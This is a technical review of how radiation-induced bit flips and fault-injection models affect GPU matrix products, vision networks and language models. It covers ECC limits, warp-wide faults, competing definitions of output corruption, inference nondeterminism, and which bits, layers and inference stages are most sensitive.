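The V100's memory is now several generations old. Google tested a newer chip, its Trillium TPU, with protons in 2025, and ECC detected 203 memory errors that it couldn't repair. If Trillium's ECC can repair any single wrong bit, each of those errors involved at least two wrong bits.

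### The shapes of damage in a matrix product

One upset can also spoil many values through the calculation itself. Each element of a matrix product C = AB is a sum:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}\,B_{kj}$$

If a fault corrupts the running total for one output element, only that element is wrong. If it corrupts a stored copy of one input, such as $A_{ik}$, every element in row *i* of the output that the GPU computes from that copy will be wrong. A corrupted copy of $B_{kj}$ does the same to column *j*.

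The 2022 neutron study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. A "single" error is one wrong element, a "line" is several in the same row or column, a "square" is four or more in a rectangle, and "random" errors have no pattern. The team multiplied matrices large enough to use the whole GPU, 2,048 elements on a side for the K40 and 16,384 for the V100. In most cases, more than one element was wrong. Double strikes were too rare in the beam to explain most of these cases.

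Square patterns of corrupted values come from the way a GPU divides the work. It cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for the cache of one processing block, and many threads compute each tile together. If a fault assigns a thread to the wrong place, or some threads fail to wait for the others, the whole tile is likely to be wrong. The researchers think squares may be the most harmful pattern for a neural network.

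ECC mainly removes single and line errors, the milder shapes, because these often start in the registers and caches it protects. It doesn't cover scheduling and synchronisation, where square errors start, so turning ECC on lowers the total number of errors but raises the proportion that are square.

A larger share of the errors affected a single element when the GPU multiplied the matrices with tensor cores than when it used ordinary instructions. Tensor cores also lowered the silent error rate for 16-bit numbers but raised it by about 20% for 32-bit numbers. The team attributes the increase to the extra hardware that converts the inputs to 16 bits. Crashes and hangs were more frequent with tensor cores in both formats.

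### What ECC leaves behind in a neural network

Matrix multiplication accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, so the same pattern should appear in the networks' outputs. On the K40 they ran YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, which find objects in pictures, and ResNet, which classifies whole pictures. They counted added objects, missed objects and wrong classes as critical errors, and called the remaining silent errors tolerable.

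For YOLOv1, 8% of silent errors were critical without ECC and 61% with it. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25%. Slides by Rech, one of the researchers, report a rise from 8% to 16% for ResNet.

These percentages are shares of a total that ECC lowered, so they don't mean that ECC made the GPU more dangerous. The two versions of the study differ on how much ECC lowered it. In the journal version, the silent error rates with ECC are 21%, 13.6% and 22% "less than" those without it. The short conference version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), gives the rates with ECC as 21%, 13.6% and 22% of those without it.

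The conference wording is much more plausible. If ECC had removed only 21% of YOLOv1's silent errors while the critical share rose from 8% to 61%, critical errors would have become six times as frequent, and it is hard to see how ECC could do that. With the conference figures, every 100 silent errors without ECC correspond to the following numbers:

| Network | Critical, without ECC | Silent errors left with ECC | Critical, with ECC |
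|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8 | 21 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| ResNet | 8 | 22 | 3.5 |

ECC removed most of the tolerable errors in all three networks. For YOLOv1, they fell from 92 to about 8. Critical errors fell by about a third for Faster R-CNN and by more than half for ResNet, so the paper's conclusion that ECC is "ineffective in reducing critical errors" seems too strong for these two. Critical errors appeared to increase for YOLOv1, but this may be chance, since ECC has no obvious way to cause so many new ones. ECC increased crashes and other detected failures by up to 30%.

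A network with a low share of critical errors can still have a high rate of them. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times the silent error rate of YOLO, which the team attributes to their greater complexity. If that ratio also holds with ECC on, Faster R-CNN would produce about four times as many critical errors per hour as YOLOv1, although its share of critical errors is less than half as high.

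On the V100, the team tested only YOLOv3, and only with ECC. The critical share was 21% with 16-bit numbers and 27% with 32-bit numbers.

### One fault, 32 threads

All 32 threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, so an upset in the scheduler or instruction buffer can corrupt all 32 results.

The beam tests in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* recorded such events on a K40 with ECC on. In some, every thread in the warp had two flipped bits in the result of the same instruction. In others, every thread had a random value or a zero. One kind of event affected two warps. But most errors affected one register in one or two threads, and warp-wide events made up about a fifth of the wrong results across the seven test programs combined.

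The share of wrong results that were warp-wide varied a lot between instructions. The engineers recorded no warp-wide errors for additions, but these errors made up more than a quarter of the wrong results for floating-point multiply-adds, the main instruction in a matrix multiplication without tensor cores.

Even errors confined to one thread often had more than one wrong bit. In integer addition, about three quarters of these errors had a single wrong bit, but every error recorded in floating-point multiply-adds, the instruction that matters most for an ordinary matrix multiplication, had at least two. The standard fault model, which assumes a single bit flip, therefore described none of the recorded multiply-add errors. The counts were small, so single flips may still occur in multiply-adds.

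### A mixture of faults that matched the beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then asked which injected faults would do the same damage to YOLOv3 as the neutrons. They modified NVBitFI so that it could corrupt a whole warp, and compared four fault models:

- one flipped bit in the result of one instruction
- a random value in place of that result
- a random value in every thread of a warp
- a zero in every thread of a warp

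The two warp-wide models came from earlier register-transfer-level simulations of a GPU, where single faults in shared circuits had affected all 32 threads in a warp. For each number format, the team injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3 and 644 into a plain matrix multiplication.

In the matrix multiplication, a single flip always left exactly one wrong element, so single-flip injections could not have produced the squares of wrong elements in the beam results. Without tensor cores, warp-wide faults produced squares in 99% of cases for 16-bit numbers and 95% for 32-bit numbers, compared with 95% and 69% with tensor cores. The team thinks the rates were lower with tensor cores partly because they round numbers differently, which can hide some of the errors.

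The critical shares for YOLOv3 were as follows. The paper gives the shares for single flips and for the mixture only as ratios, so those two rows are calculated from its other figures.

| Source of errors | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Single flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mixture of all four fault models | about 24% | about 27% |
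| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The mixture's critical share was 3.53 times that of single flips for 16-bit numbers and 8.66 times for 32-bit numbers. In both formats, it was close to the share measured in the beam. Injecting only single flips would have made errors in YOLOv3 seem far less harmful than they were in the beam.

The size of the wrong values can matter more than their number. When the team put zeros in all 32 threads of a warp, only 4% of the injections changed YOLOv3's 32-bit output. A random value in a single thread did more harm, because a random pattern of bits often represents a huge number.

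### How far the mixture carries over

These results are evidence against the second premise, that injected faults resemble real ones, at least for campaigns that use only single flips. They don't yet establish that the mixture is the right replacement. The team already had the beam results when it chose and judged the fault models, and it tested the match on only one network running on one GPU. It didn't predict the critical share for another network before measuring it.

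A match in the critical share is also a weak test, because many mixtures can produce the same number. If a third of the silent errors came from single flips and the rest from random values in one thread, with no warp-wide faults, the figures in the table would give a critical share of about 20% for 16-bit numbers and 27% for 32-bit numbers. That fits the beam results at least as well as the published mixture does. The squares in the matrix products are better evidence that warp-wide faults occur, since a fault in one thread normally spoils only one or two elements. But they don't establish that half of all faults are warp-wide, as in the published mixture, and the K40 tests suggest a smaller share.

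The choice of pictures is another weakness. Testing every picture from the beam experiment would have taken too long, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed pictures in which the beam had already caused critical errors. Detection may be easily upset in some of these pictures, for example because the network barely recognises a pedestrian. Injection would then give a higher critical share than on all the pictures, and the agreement with the beam would be partly accidental. This affects the comparison between the mixture and single flips less, because both used the same pictures.

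The beam also hit the V100's stacked memory. Sullivan and colleagues found that some particles flip more bits in V100 memory than the usual error-correcting code can handle. A few of YOLOv3's silent errors may therefore have started in memory, where NVBitFI can't inject faults.

Whether the mixture would fit other hardware depends on how that hardware divides its work. On the H100, a single tensor-core instruction can involve four warps, or 128 threads, and none of the four fault models covers a fault in such an instruction. The Coral TPU that Coelho and colleagues tested has no warps, so the values corrupted by one upset would depend on how data moves through its grid of multipliers.

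There is better evidence that the general finding carries over to other models on NVIDIA GPUs. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (2024) derived a new fault model for vision transformers from beam data and more than 600 hours of software injection, instead of adopting the one for YOLOv3. According to a summary of that study in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026), ECC reduced silent errors without eliminating them, and upsets in the warp scheduler or in memory shared between threads could produce huge or invalid numbers that changed the model's answer. The 2024 study's defence, which locates and corrects such values, fixed 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time. Warp-wide faults are therefore worth including in any injection campaign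 on these GPUs, but their proportion has to come from a beam test of similar hardware and software.

### Why several random flips are not a substitute

Flipping several random bits in each run does not reproduce these faults, because random flips land far apart. In a product of two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, a second wrong element placed at random has about one chance in 135,000 of falling within the same group of 32 as the first, whereas a scheduler fault can corrupt all 32 at once. Experiments on language models that inject several independent flips have the same limitation.

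Memory has the same problem, and its size is easy to calculate from a study by Ahmadilivani and colleagues. They flipped random bits in the weights of two small vision transformers, with and without ECC, and measured how often the models still classified pictures correctly. In 32-bit format, each model has about 182 million bits of weights, or 2.84 million 64-bit words. ECC adds eight check bits to each word, for a total of 72. With ECC, accuracy stayed high until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong.

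That threshold is roughly where random flips begin to fall into the same word. If each bit flips with probability *q*, the expected number of words with two wrong bits is about

$$2.84 \times 10^6 \times \frac{72 \times 71}{2} \times q^2$$

For *q* = 10⁻⁵ this is 0.7, and for *q* = 10⁻⁴ it is 73. So it takes about 2,000 random flips, including those in the check bits, before even one word is likely to have an error that ECC can't repair. In more than a fifth of the errors in the beam test of the V100's memory, a single event put several wrong bits into one byte.

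Random flips therefore make ECC look much stronger than it is against a single particle. They also require an unrealistic number of particles. At the rate neutrons flip cache bits in the ARM A9, a memory of this size would have one flip about every 20 years. Stacked memory has a different rate, but 2,000 flips at once do not occur in ordinary operation at ground level.

The choice of fault model can make a defence look better than it is. Ahmadilivani and colleagues propose to protect the highest exponent bit of each weight by storing two extra copies of it in the two lowest fraction bits, which hardly affect the weight's value. Before each inference, the software takes a majority vote among the three. In tests with random flips, this worked better than ECC, and the researchers suggest that many systems could do without ECC. But the two copies are next to each other, so one particle can flip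 both. The software then replaces the correct original with the wrong value, which changes the most important bit of the weight. Without the defence, the same particle would have changed only the two least important bits.

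## What counts as a corrupted output

Published studies use different rules for deciding which outputs count as corrupted. The choice of rule can matter as much as the fault model, because the same bit flip may count as a silent corruption under one rule and a masked fault under another.

### One flip, four definitions

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest score.

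Suppose a model has written that the physicist Richard Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in. The leading candidates for the next token are "Queens", with a logit of 20.125, and "New", with 20.0. A particle then flips the second-lowest fraction bit of the logit for "New", which in bfloat16 raises it to 20.25. The model now writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York". Whether this is a corruption depends on the definition:

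1. *Any bit of the result differs from the reference run.* The flip counts because a logit changed. It would count even if it had hit the logit of a token with no chance of being picked.
2. *Any generated token differs.* The flip counts because the text changed. A flip in the logit of a hopeless token would not.
3. *The task score falls.* The flip doesn't count if the test asks for Feynman's city of birth, because both answers are right.
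4. *The answer is wrong in a way that matters to its user.* The flip doesn't count for a reader who wanted to know the city. It might for one who needed the borough.

The fourth definition is the strictest reading of a critical error. It is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what the user wanted. A test score is only a partial substitute, because a test that checks only the final number in a mathematics answer will miss a corrupted explanation above it.

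### What a task score measures

*Not All Errors Are Equal* uses the third definition. It compares the accuracy of three language models on 13 tasks with and without injected faults. In its multiple-choice tasks, the first generated token determines the answer, so a fault in a later generation step can change the text but not the score. That fault would count as silent corruption in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, which uses the second definition.

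A score also shows only the net effect of faults, because a fault can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In a few of the comparisons in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, accuracy was slightly higher with faults than without. The researchers attribute changes of less than 0.1 percentage points to noise in the software that extracts the answer from the text. Scores are also of little use for detecting corruption when the model is bad at the task. On questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the models did little better than guessing, and replacing one guess with another hardly changes the average score.

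*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* tests accuracy using only questions that the model reliably answers correctly without faults. It reports a "functional probability", the share of all runs that give the correct answer. A crash lowers this figure as much as a wrong answer does, so it isn't a rate of silent corruption. It also isn't comparable with a drop in an ordinary benchmark score.

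### Different answers from healthy hardware

The first two definitions assume that a second fault-free run would match the reference run. Random sampling and differences in rounding can both prevent a match. Greedy decoding or reusing the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) removes the randomness but not the differences in rounding.

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Just above 1, the values this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 then rounds up to 1.0078. If the small numbers are added to 1.0 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.0. The two totals differ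 only in the lowest fraction bit, as they would if radiation had flipped that bit.

On a busy server, the order of additions changes constantly. The server processes requests in batches, and the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the GPU itself does not behave erratically, since it gave identical results when it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

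The company then sent a large language model the same prompt, asking about Feynman, 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", the same split as in the imagined flip. The most common text appeared 78 times. If that text were the reference, the other 922 runs would count as corrupted under the second definition, although no hardware had failed.

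In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often changing the batch size alters the next token when the preceding text is the same. Across five models and three sets of problems, the token changed in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, mostly where two tokens had nearly equal scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%, or about one token in 208. If these changes are independent, about three quarters of 300-token answers would differ from the reference in at least one token.

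Ordinary rounding changes outputs far more often than radiation does. At one change per 208 tokens, a GPU that generates 1,000 tokens a second would produce about five changes a second. The rough ground-level estimate from Google's TPU test was one silent corruption per chip every 1,000 years or more. Rounding would then change tokens more than a hundred billion times as often as radiation causes a silent corruption. The comparison mixes different chips and models, but rounding would still be far more frequent even if the ratio were off by a factor of a thousand.

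Task scores also vary with hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems and 1.04 points, or about five answers, on a set of 500 problems. A particle that spoils one answer in the 500-problem set lowers the score by 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from this variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the variation is large enough to invalidate benchmark comparisons that ignore it.

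### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the new routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Higher precision also helps, because smaller rounding errors rarely change which token ranks first. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of accuracy fell to 0.37 points or less for all four models on three benchmarks. To save memory, they propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

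Other methods keep the fast routines and correct their results. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) let the server generate text as usual, recompute it in groups of a fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the two leading scores are close, about 15% of steps for one model and about half for another. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to give them repeatable shapes, so most of the GPU's routines can stay unchanged.

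A "deterministic" setting doesn't always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. They checked whether the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical when they changed the batch, split the prompt into pieces, reused stored results from an earlier request, or processed generated text as if it were part of the prompt. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Google's Gemma 3, all four failed at least part of each test, and when generated text was processed as prompt, only 3 to 192 of 384 pairs matched, depending on the configuration. The team's own formally verified engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

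### Reference runs in the laboratory and in production

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the model, prompt, chip, software, batch and random seed constant. If fault-free runs then match bit for bit, any difference in a run with an injected fault comes from the fault. *Not All Errors Are Equal* uses greedy decoding for this reason. The injection tool must also handle the reference run in the same way as the faulty one. The tool in that study processes the last token of the prompt in a separate step, and Qin and colleagues found that splitting a prompt can change the logits even without a fault.

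An exact reference also makes rare errors much easier to count. Google's orbital estimate was about one silent error per 3.6 million inferences, so with exact references 360 million inferences would yield about 100 errors. Now suppose that there is no exact reference and that rounding changes half of all answers. The measured share of changed answers then has a standard error of 0.5/√*n* after *n* inferences. To detect an excess of one in 3.6 million, the standard error should be at most half that size, which requires

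$$n = \left(2 \times 0.5 \times 3.6 \times 10^6\right)^2 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$$

or 13 trillion inferences. Even that assumes that the rounding rate stays perfectly constant while the load on the server changes.

Repeatable output can still be wrong, and Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism doesn't require correct logits. A chip with a permanent defect may repeat the same mistake, and a flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every answer until the software reloads the weights. The reference output therefore has to come from a run known to be healthy, and an immediate repeat on the same chip may not be healthy.

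A production service usually has no such run. Its batches change from moment to moment, and it may use several kinds of chip. Deterministic modes are also slow. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed deterministic output, the server's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. In January 2026 they described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking. An engine built by Qin and colleagues generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, though still more slowly than the default modes. But even a deterministic service has to process a request again to get an answer to compare with the first.

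Checking a finished answer takes less compute than generating it again. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a trusted copy of the model processes the prompt and answer together, using the same random seed to compute which token it would have generated at each position. On healthy systems, over 98% of the tokens match. The method can reliably detect that a provider has compressed the model's weights to 4 bits by pooling evidence from 300 tokens. A persistent fault would leave similar evidence, but a flip that changes one token is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mismatch.

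A very unlikely token would be more suspicious. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, the token from the reference run was always among the top three candidates for four of the models. But for the fifth, about 10% of the changes involved a token outside the top 50, so even a very unlikely token doesn't prove that the hardware failed. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI providers, describes the lack of a well-defined "ground truth" run as a central difficulty. It proposes an idealised full-precision calculation as the reference and measures how far the real one deviates from it.

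### Wrong answers with many possible causes

Some corrupted answers will be fluent, plausible and false. Language models also produce such answers on healthy hardware, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether a bit flip caused the error.

Even faults that affect many users can be hard to identify. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One was a misconfiguration of TPU servers that corrupted some outputs for about nine days, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic said the three bugs together produced a confusing mix of reports that pointed to no single cause. Karvonen and colleagues note that one fault went undetected for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. These were software faults, but radiation could cause similar symptoms. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a DeepSeek model sometimes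 switched from English to Chinese after a fault injection.

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) diagnose software faults of this kind by comparing the intermediate values of a suspect system with those of a trusted one. On 17 real bugs, their tool had a first-attempt accuracy of 80%. The method works because a software bug persists when engineers rerun the request. After a single-event upset, the rerun will probably give the right answer, leaving the tool no error to trace.

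### Training runs

Training has no single correct result to compare with. Two healthy runs that process the same data in a different order end with different weights, so a difference in the weights isn't evidence of damage. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which shows how badly the model predicts its training data. It fluctuates from step to step, and Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that these fluctuations can hide silent corruption.

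A system that ByteDance uses in its training runs checks individual operations. It flags a suspicious calculation, repeats it later on the same inputs and compares the results bit by bit. This works only for operations that give the same result every time on healthy hardware. A mismatch shows that a calculation went wrong, but not whether the error made the finished model worse.

Other studies measure the effect on the model instead. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studied permanent faults, found that training could produce different weights and behaviour while the loss looked normal. *TrainSDC* (2026) measures damage by the loss, whether training converges and the quality of the final model. Some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates, so the number of corruptions counted also depends on when the experimenters check.

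### The definition behind each percentage

| Study | What counts as an error | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho and colleagues, Coral TPU in a neutron beam | Any difference in the scores for the possible classes | First |
| Memon and colleagues, accelerator in a proton beam | A wrong winning class | Second, with a class instead of a token |
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, main results | Any changed token | Second |
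| The same study, accuracy tests | A wrong answer or a crash | Third, with crashes included |
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | A fall in accuracy over a whole task | Third |
| Lei and colleagues, training | Different bits when an operation runs again | First, for one operation |
| *TrainSDC*, training | Worse loss, convergence or final quality | Third, approximately |

None of these studies uses the fourth definition. The counts of critical errors in image detection come closest, because a missed pedestrian would matter to almost anyone who relies on the system. To apply the definition to a language model, someone would have to read the corrupted answers and know what each user needed.

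## Where a flip does most harm when a language model runs

A bit flip in a running language model can land in a weight, an intermediate value or a memory address, and it can happen while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. To find out where flips do most harm, experimenters make a sensitivity profile. They fix one feature of the fault, such as the bit position, choose everything else at random, and do several hundred runs before moving to the next position. Because they randomize the other features in the same way each time, any difference in outcomes that is too large for chance comes from the bit position. The method works equally well for instruction types, layers, components and stages of inference. Guanpeng Li and colleagues made such profiles for earlier neural networks in 2017.

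Three studies from 2026 apply the method to language models, using different kinds of fault. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* injects faults into machine instructions on an A100 GPU. The researchers extended NVBitFI to inject up to eight faults per run and to restrict them to one instruction type or bit position. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They did 500 runs for each instruction type or bit position, and 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model in the other experiments.

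*Not All Errors Are Equal* uses LLMFI, a tool that works inside PyTorch, the software framework that runs the model. LLMFI flips one bit, either in an activation to imitate a fault in the arithmetic units or in a weight to imitate a fault in memory. The researchers tested three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks and ran every question ten times in each setting.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flip many weight bits at once. Their tool, LLMEI, lets the user set a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong. They tried rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ on competition mathematics and programming problems, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

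### Masked, silent and crashed runs

Of the three studies, only *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports crashes as well as wrong outputs. With one flip per run, 78.3% of flips were masked on average, and the other 21.7% caused silent corruption or a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), such as a crash. A separate experiment with 3,000 runs per model produced 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, about 1.1% of flips corrupted the output silently, which leaves about 20.6% that caused a DUE. The results for individual bit positions are consistent with this split.

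Crashes are so common because much of a GPU's work is computing memory addresses. A bit flip in an address often makes it point to memory that the program isn't allowed to use, and the GPU then stops the program. Invalid addresses, registers and operands accounted for more than 90% of the DUEs. The integer instructions that help compute addresses were among the most vulnerable, while tensor-core multiplications and floating-point additions were among the least.

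Unlike the crashes, silent errors came mostly from wrong numbers. In 89% of the 200 cases the flip produced a wrong number, usually a very large one. In the other 11% it produced a wrong but valid address, so the GPU read or wrote the wrong place without raising an error. LLMFI and LLMEI change only the model's numbers, not its addresses, so they can't reproduce most of the crashes.

With eight flips per run, the share of runs that failed in either way rose to 85.6%. This is almost exactly what the single-flip result predicts. If each flip has an independent 21.7% chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

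$$1 - 0.783^8 = 85.9\%$$

The runs with several flips therefore add little to the single-flip results, and natural radiation would almost never cause eight independent flips while a model generates one answer.

### The highest exponent bit

Bit position has the clearest effect, and the studies that tested it agree. In the instruction-level tests, flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit register, the highest exponent bit of a floating-point number, silently corrupted the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. In one case, the flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the low-order bits corrupted the output in less than 1% of runs. The differences among those bits are too small to rank them reliably, because one error in 500 runs is 0.2%.

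The researchers tested only ten of the 32 bit positions and may have missed an important one. A GPU register can hold two 16-bit numbers side by side, and when it does, the highest exponent bit of the lower number is bit 14, which they didn't test.

Crashes depended much less on bit position. Flips in bit 0 caused more crashes than flips in the other low bits, 26.4% on average, possibly because they make even addresses odd and most data must start at an even address.

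*Not All Errors Are Equal* makes it possible to work out how much of the total harm comes from this one bit. Its models use FP16, in which bit 14 is the highest exponent bit. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi model answers 84.00% of the yes-or-no questions in a test called BoolQ correctly. When the researchers always flipped bit 14 of an activation during the reading of the prompt, accuracy fell to 62.79%, a loss of 21.2 percentage points. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16, which should cost

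$$\frac{21.2}{16} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

Random flips at the same stage also reduced accuracy by 1.3 points, so bit 14 seems to account for nearly all of that loss. But the results for single bit positions are noisy. With some other bits, accuracy was as high as 92.89%, nine points above the fault-free figure.

The same reasoning explains the effect of double flips. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight are twice as likely as one to include bit 14. Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks fell by 1.6 points with single flips and by 3.6 with double flips, a little more than twice as much.

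### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, which it reads at every step as it writes the answer. LLMFI treats the step that produces the first token as a separate stage. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for the three models, in percentage points, on BoolQ and on HumanEval, a programming test.

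| When the fault occurs | BoolQ, activation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, activation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.90 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 4.20 |
| Producing the first token | 4.24 | 0.59 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| Producing a later token | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The zeros for BoolQ occur because the first token is the answer in that test. Flipped activations do the most harm at the first token because they directly affect the choice of that token. A flipped weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer, which helps explain why flipped weights matter more in the programming test.

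The table shows that each fault does more harm during the first token, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes generating that token twice and comparing the results. But later tokens can contribute more harm in total, because there are more of them and particles are equally likely to strike at any time. Suppose a program is 200 tokens long and each token takes equally long to generate. A particle is then 199 times as likely to strike during a later token as during the first. For flipped activations, each fault during a later token is about a ninth as harmful (0.44 compared with 3.95), but the later tokens together contribute about 22 times as much harm (199 × 0.44, or about 88, compared with 3.95).

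The true ratio may be higher still, because LLMFI could place a flip at any of up to 512 steps. Some of those steps came after a short program had already ended, and flips there were harmless.

Faults do more harm at some later tokens than at others. In one arithmetic problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. Phi's accuracy stayed close to 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. The researchers suggest that such steps produce a number the calculation needs or a turning point in the argument.

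Flips in the KV cache did less harm than flips in the weights, lowering scores on a set of science questions by between 0.23 and 0.78 points. The effect varied a lot between layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache but 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. The cache also grows with the conversation, so particles are more likely to hit it in a long one.

### Layers and components

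A language model passes its numbers through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Normalisation steps in between rescale the numbers. An embedding table turns tokens into numbers at the start, and an output layer turns numbers into scores for the next token at the end. The studies disagree on which of these is the most sensitive:

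| Study | Most sensitive | Least sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | Output layer | Normalisation |
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | Last three or four blocks, and the MLP's final step | The MLP's first step |
| Wen and colleagues | Attention and MLP | Embedding table |

The different fault models explain much of this. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* defines a component's vulnerability as the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of faults that visibly changed the component's result. The output layer scores highest, at more than 18% for the smallest Qwen3 model, because nothing after it can mask an error. Attention and MLP score about 3% to 6%, and normalisation below 2%.

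Wen and colleagues instead apply the same bit error rate to each component, so larger components receive more flips. In the models they profiled, MLP layers typically hold more than 60% of the weights. A high sensitivity in their results may therefore reflect a component's size more than the harm from each flip.

The output layer also matters less in larger models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, this layer multiplies 1,024 numbers by weights for each of 151,936 possible tokens, which takes about 156 million weights, or 26% of the model's 590 million parameters. In a 100-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary and 10,000 numbers per token, the share would be 1.5%.

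The evidence on which layers are most vulnerable is weak. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Phi's accuracy on the science questions was 81.26% to 82.21% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.16% to 80.39% with faults in the last three. Lower accuracy with late faults makes sense, because an error near the end passes through fewer normalisation steps, but the difference is only one or two points.

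The instruction-level study found the opposite pattern in some models, with high peaks in the first layers of GPT-2 and the larger Llama. These peaks may be partly due to chance. At the average rate, the study's 5,000 runs per model would yield only about 55 silent errors, or fewer than five per layer, so a peak at a single layer could come from just two or three errors.

The finding about the MLP's final step, which condenses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, is stronger. Faults in this step in the last block lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points in all three models. The researchers think the condensing concentrates an error, whereas the first step spreads it over a longer list.

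They then ran this step throughout Phi in 8-bit integers, which can't represent huge values. On the science questions, accuracy with a fault rose 1.25 points, from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without one fell 0.81 points, from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change therefore raises overall accuracy only if at least about four answers in ten contain a fault, and natural radiation causes faults far less often than that.

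### Four kinds of wrong answer

Wen and colleagues sort the wrong outputs into four patterns:

- token corruption, in which the text consists of repeated or meaningless tokens
- language drift, in which the text is grammatical but mixes languages, such as English and Chinese
- logical corruption, in which the text is fluent but the reasoning is wrong
- premature termination, in which the answer stops before the reasoning is complete

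In the mathematics problems, logical corruption was the most common pattern at low bit error rates. Language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption was most common at high rates. The change was more abrupt in the programming problems. Logical corruption was most common up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate every corrupted output showed token corruption.

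These rates are hard to relate to a single particle strike. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, about 112 bits are wrong at once, far more than radiation would cause during one answer. At 10⁻¹², the expected number is 0.11, so about nine runs in ten contain no flip. At the lowest rates, most of the logical errors are therefore probably the model's ordinary mistakes, unless the researchers excluded problems it also gets wrong without faults.

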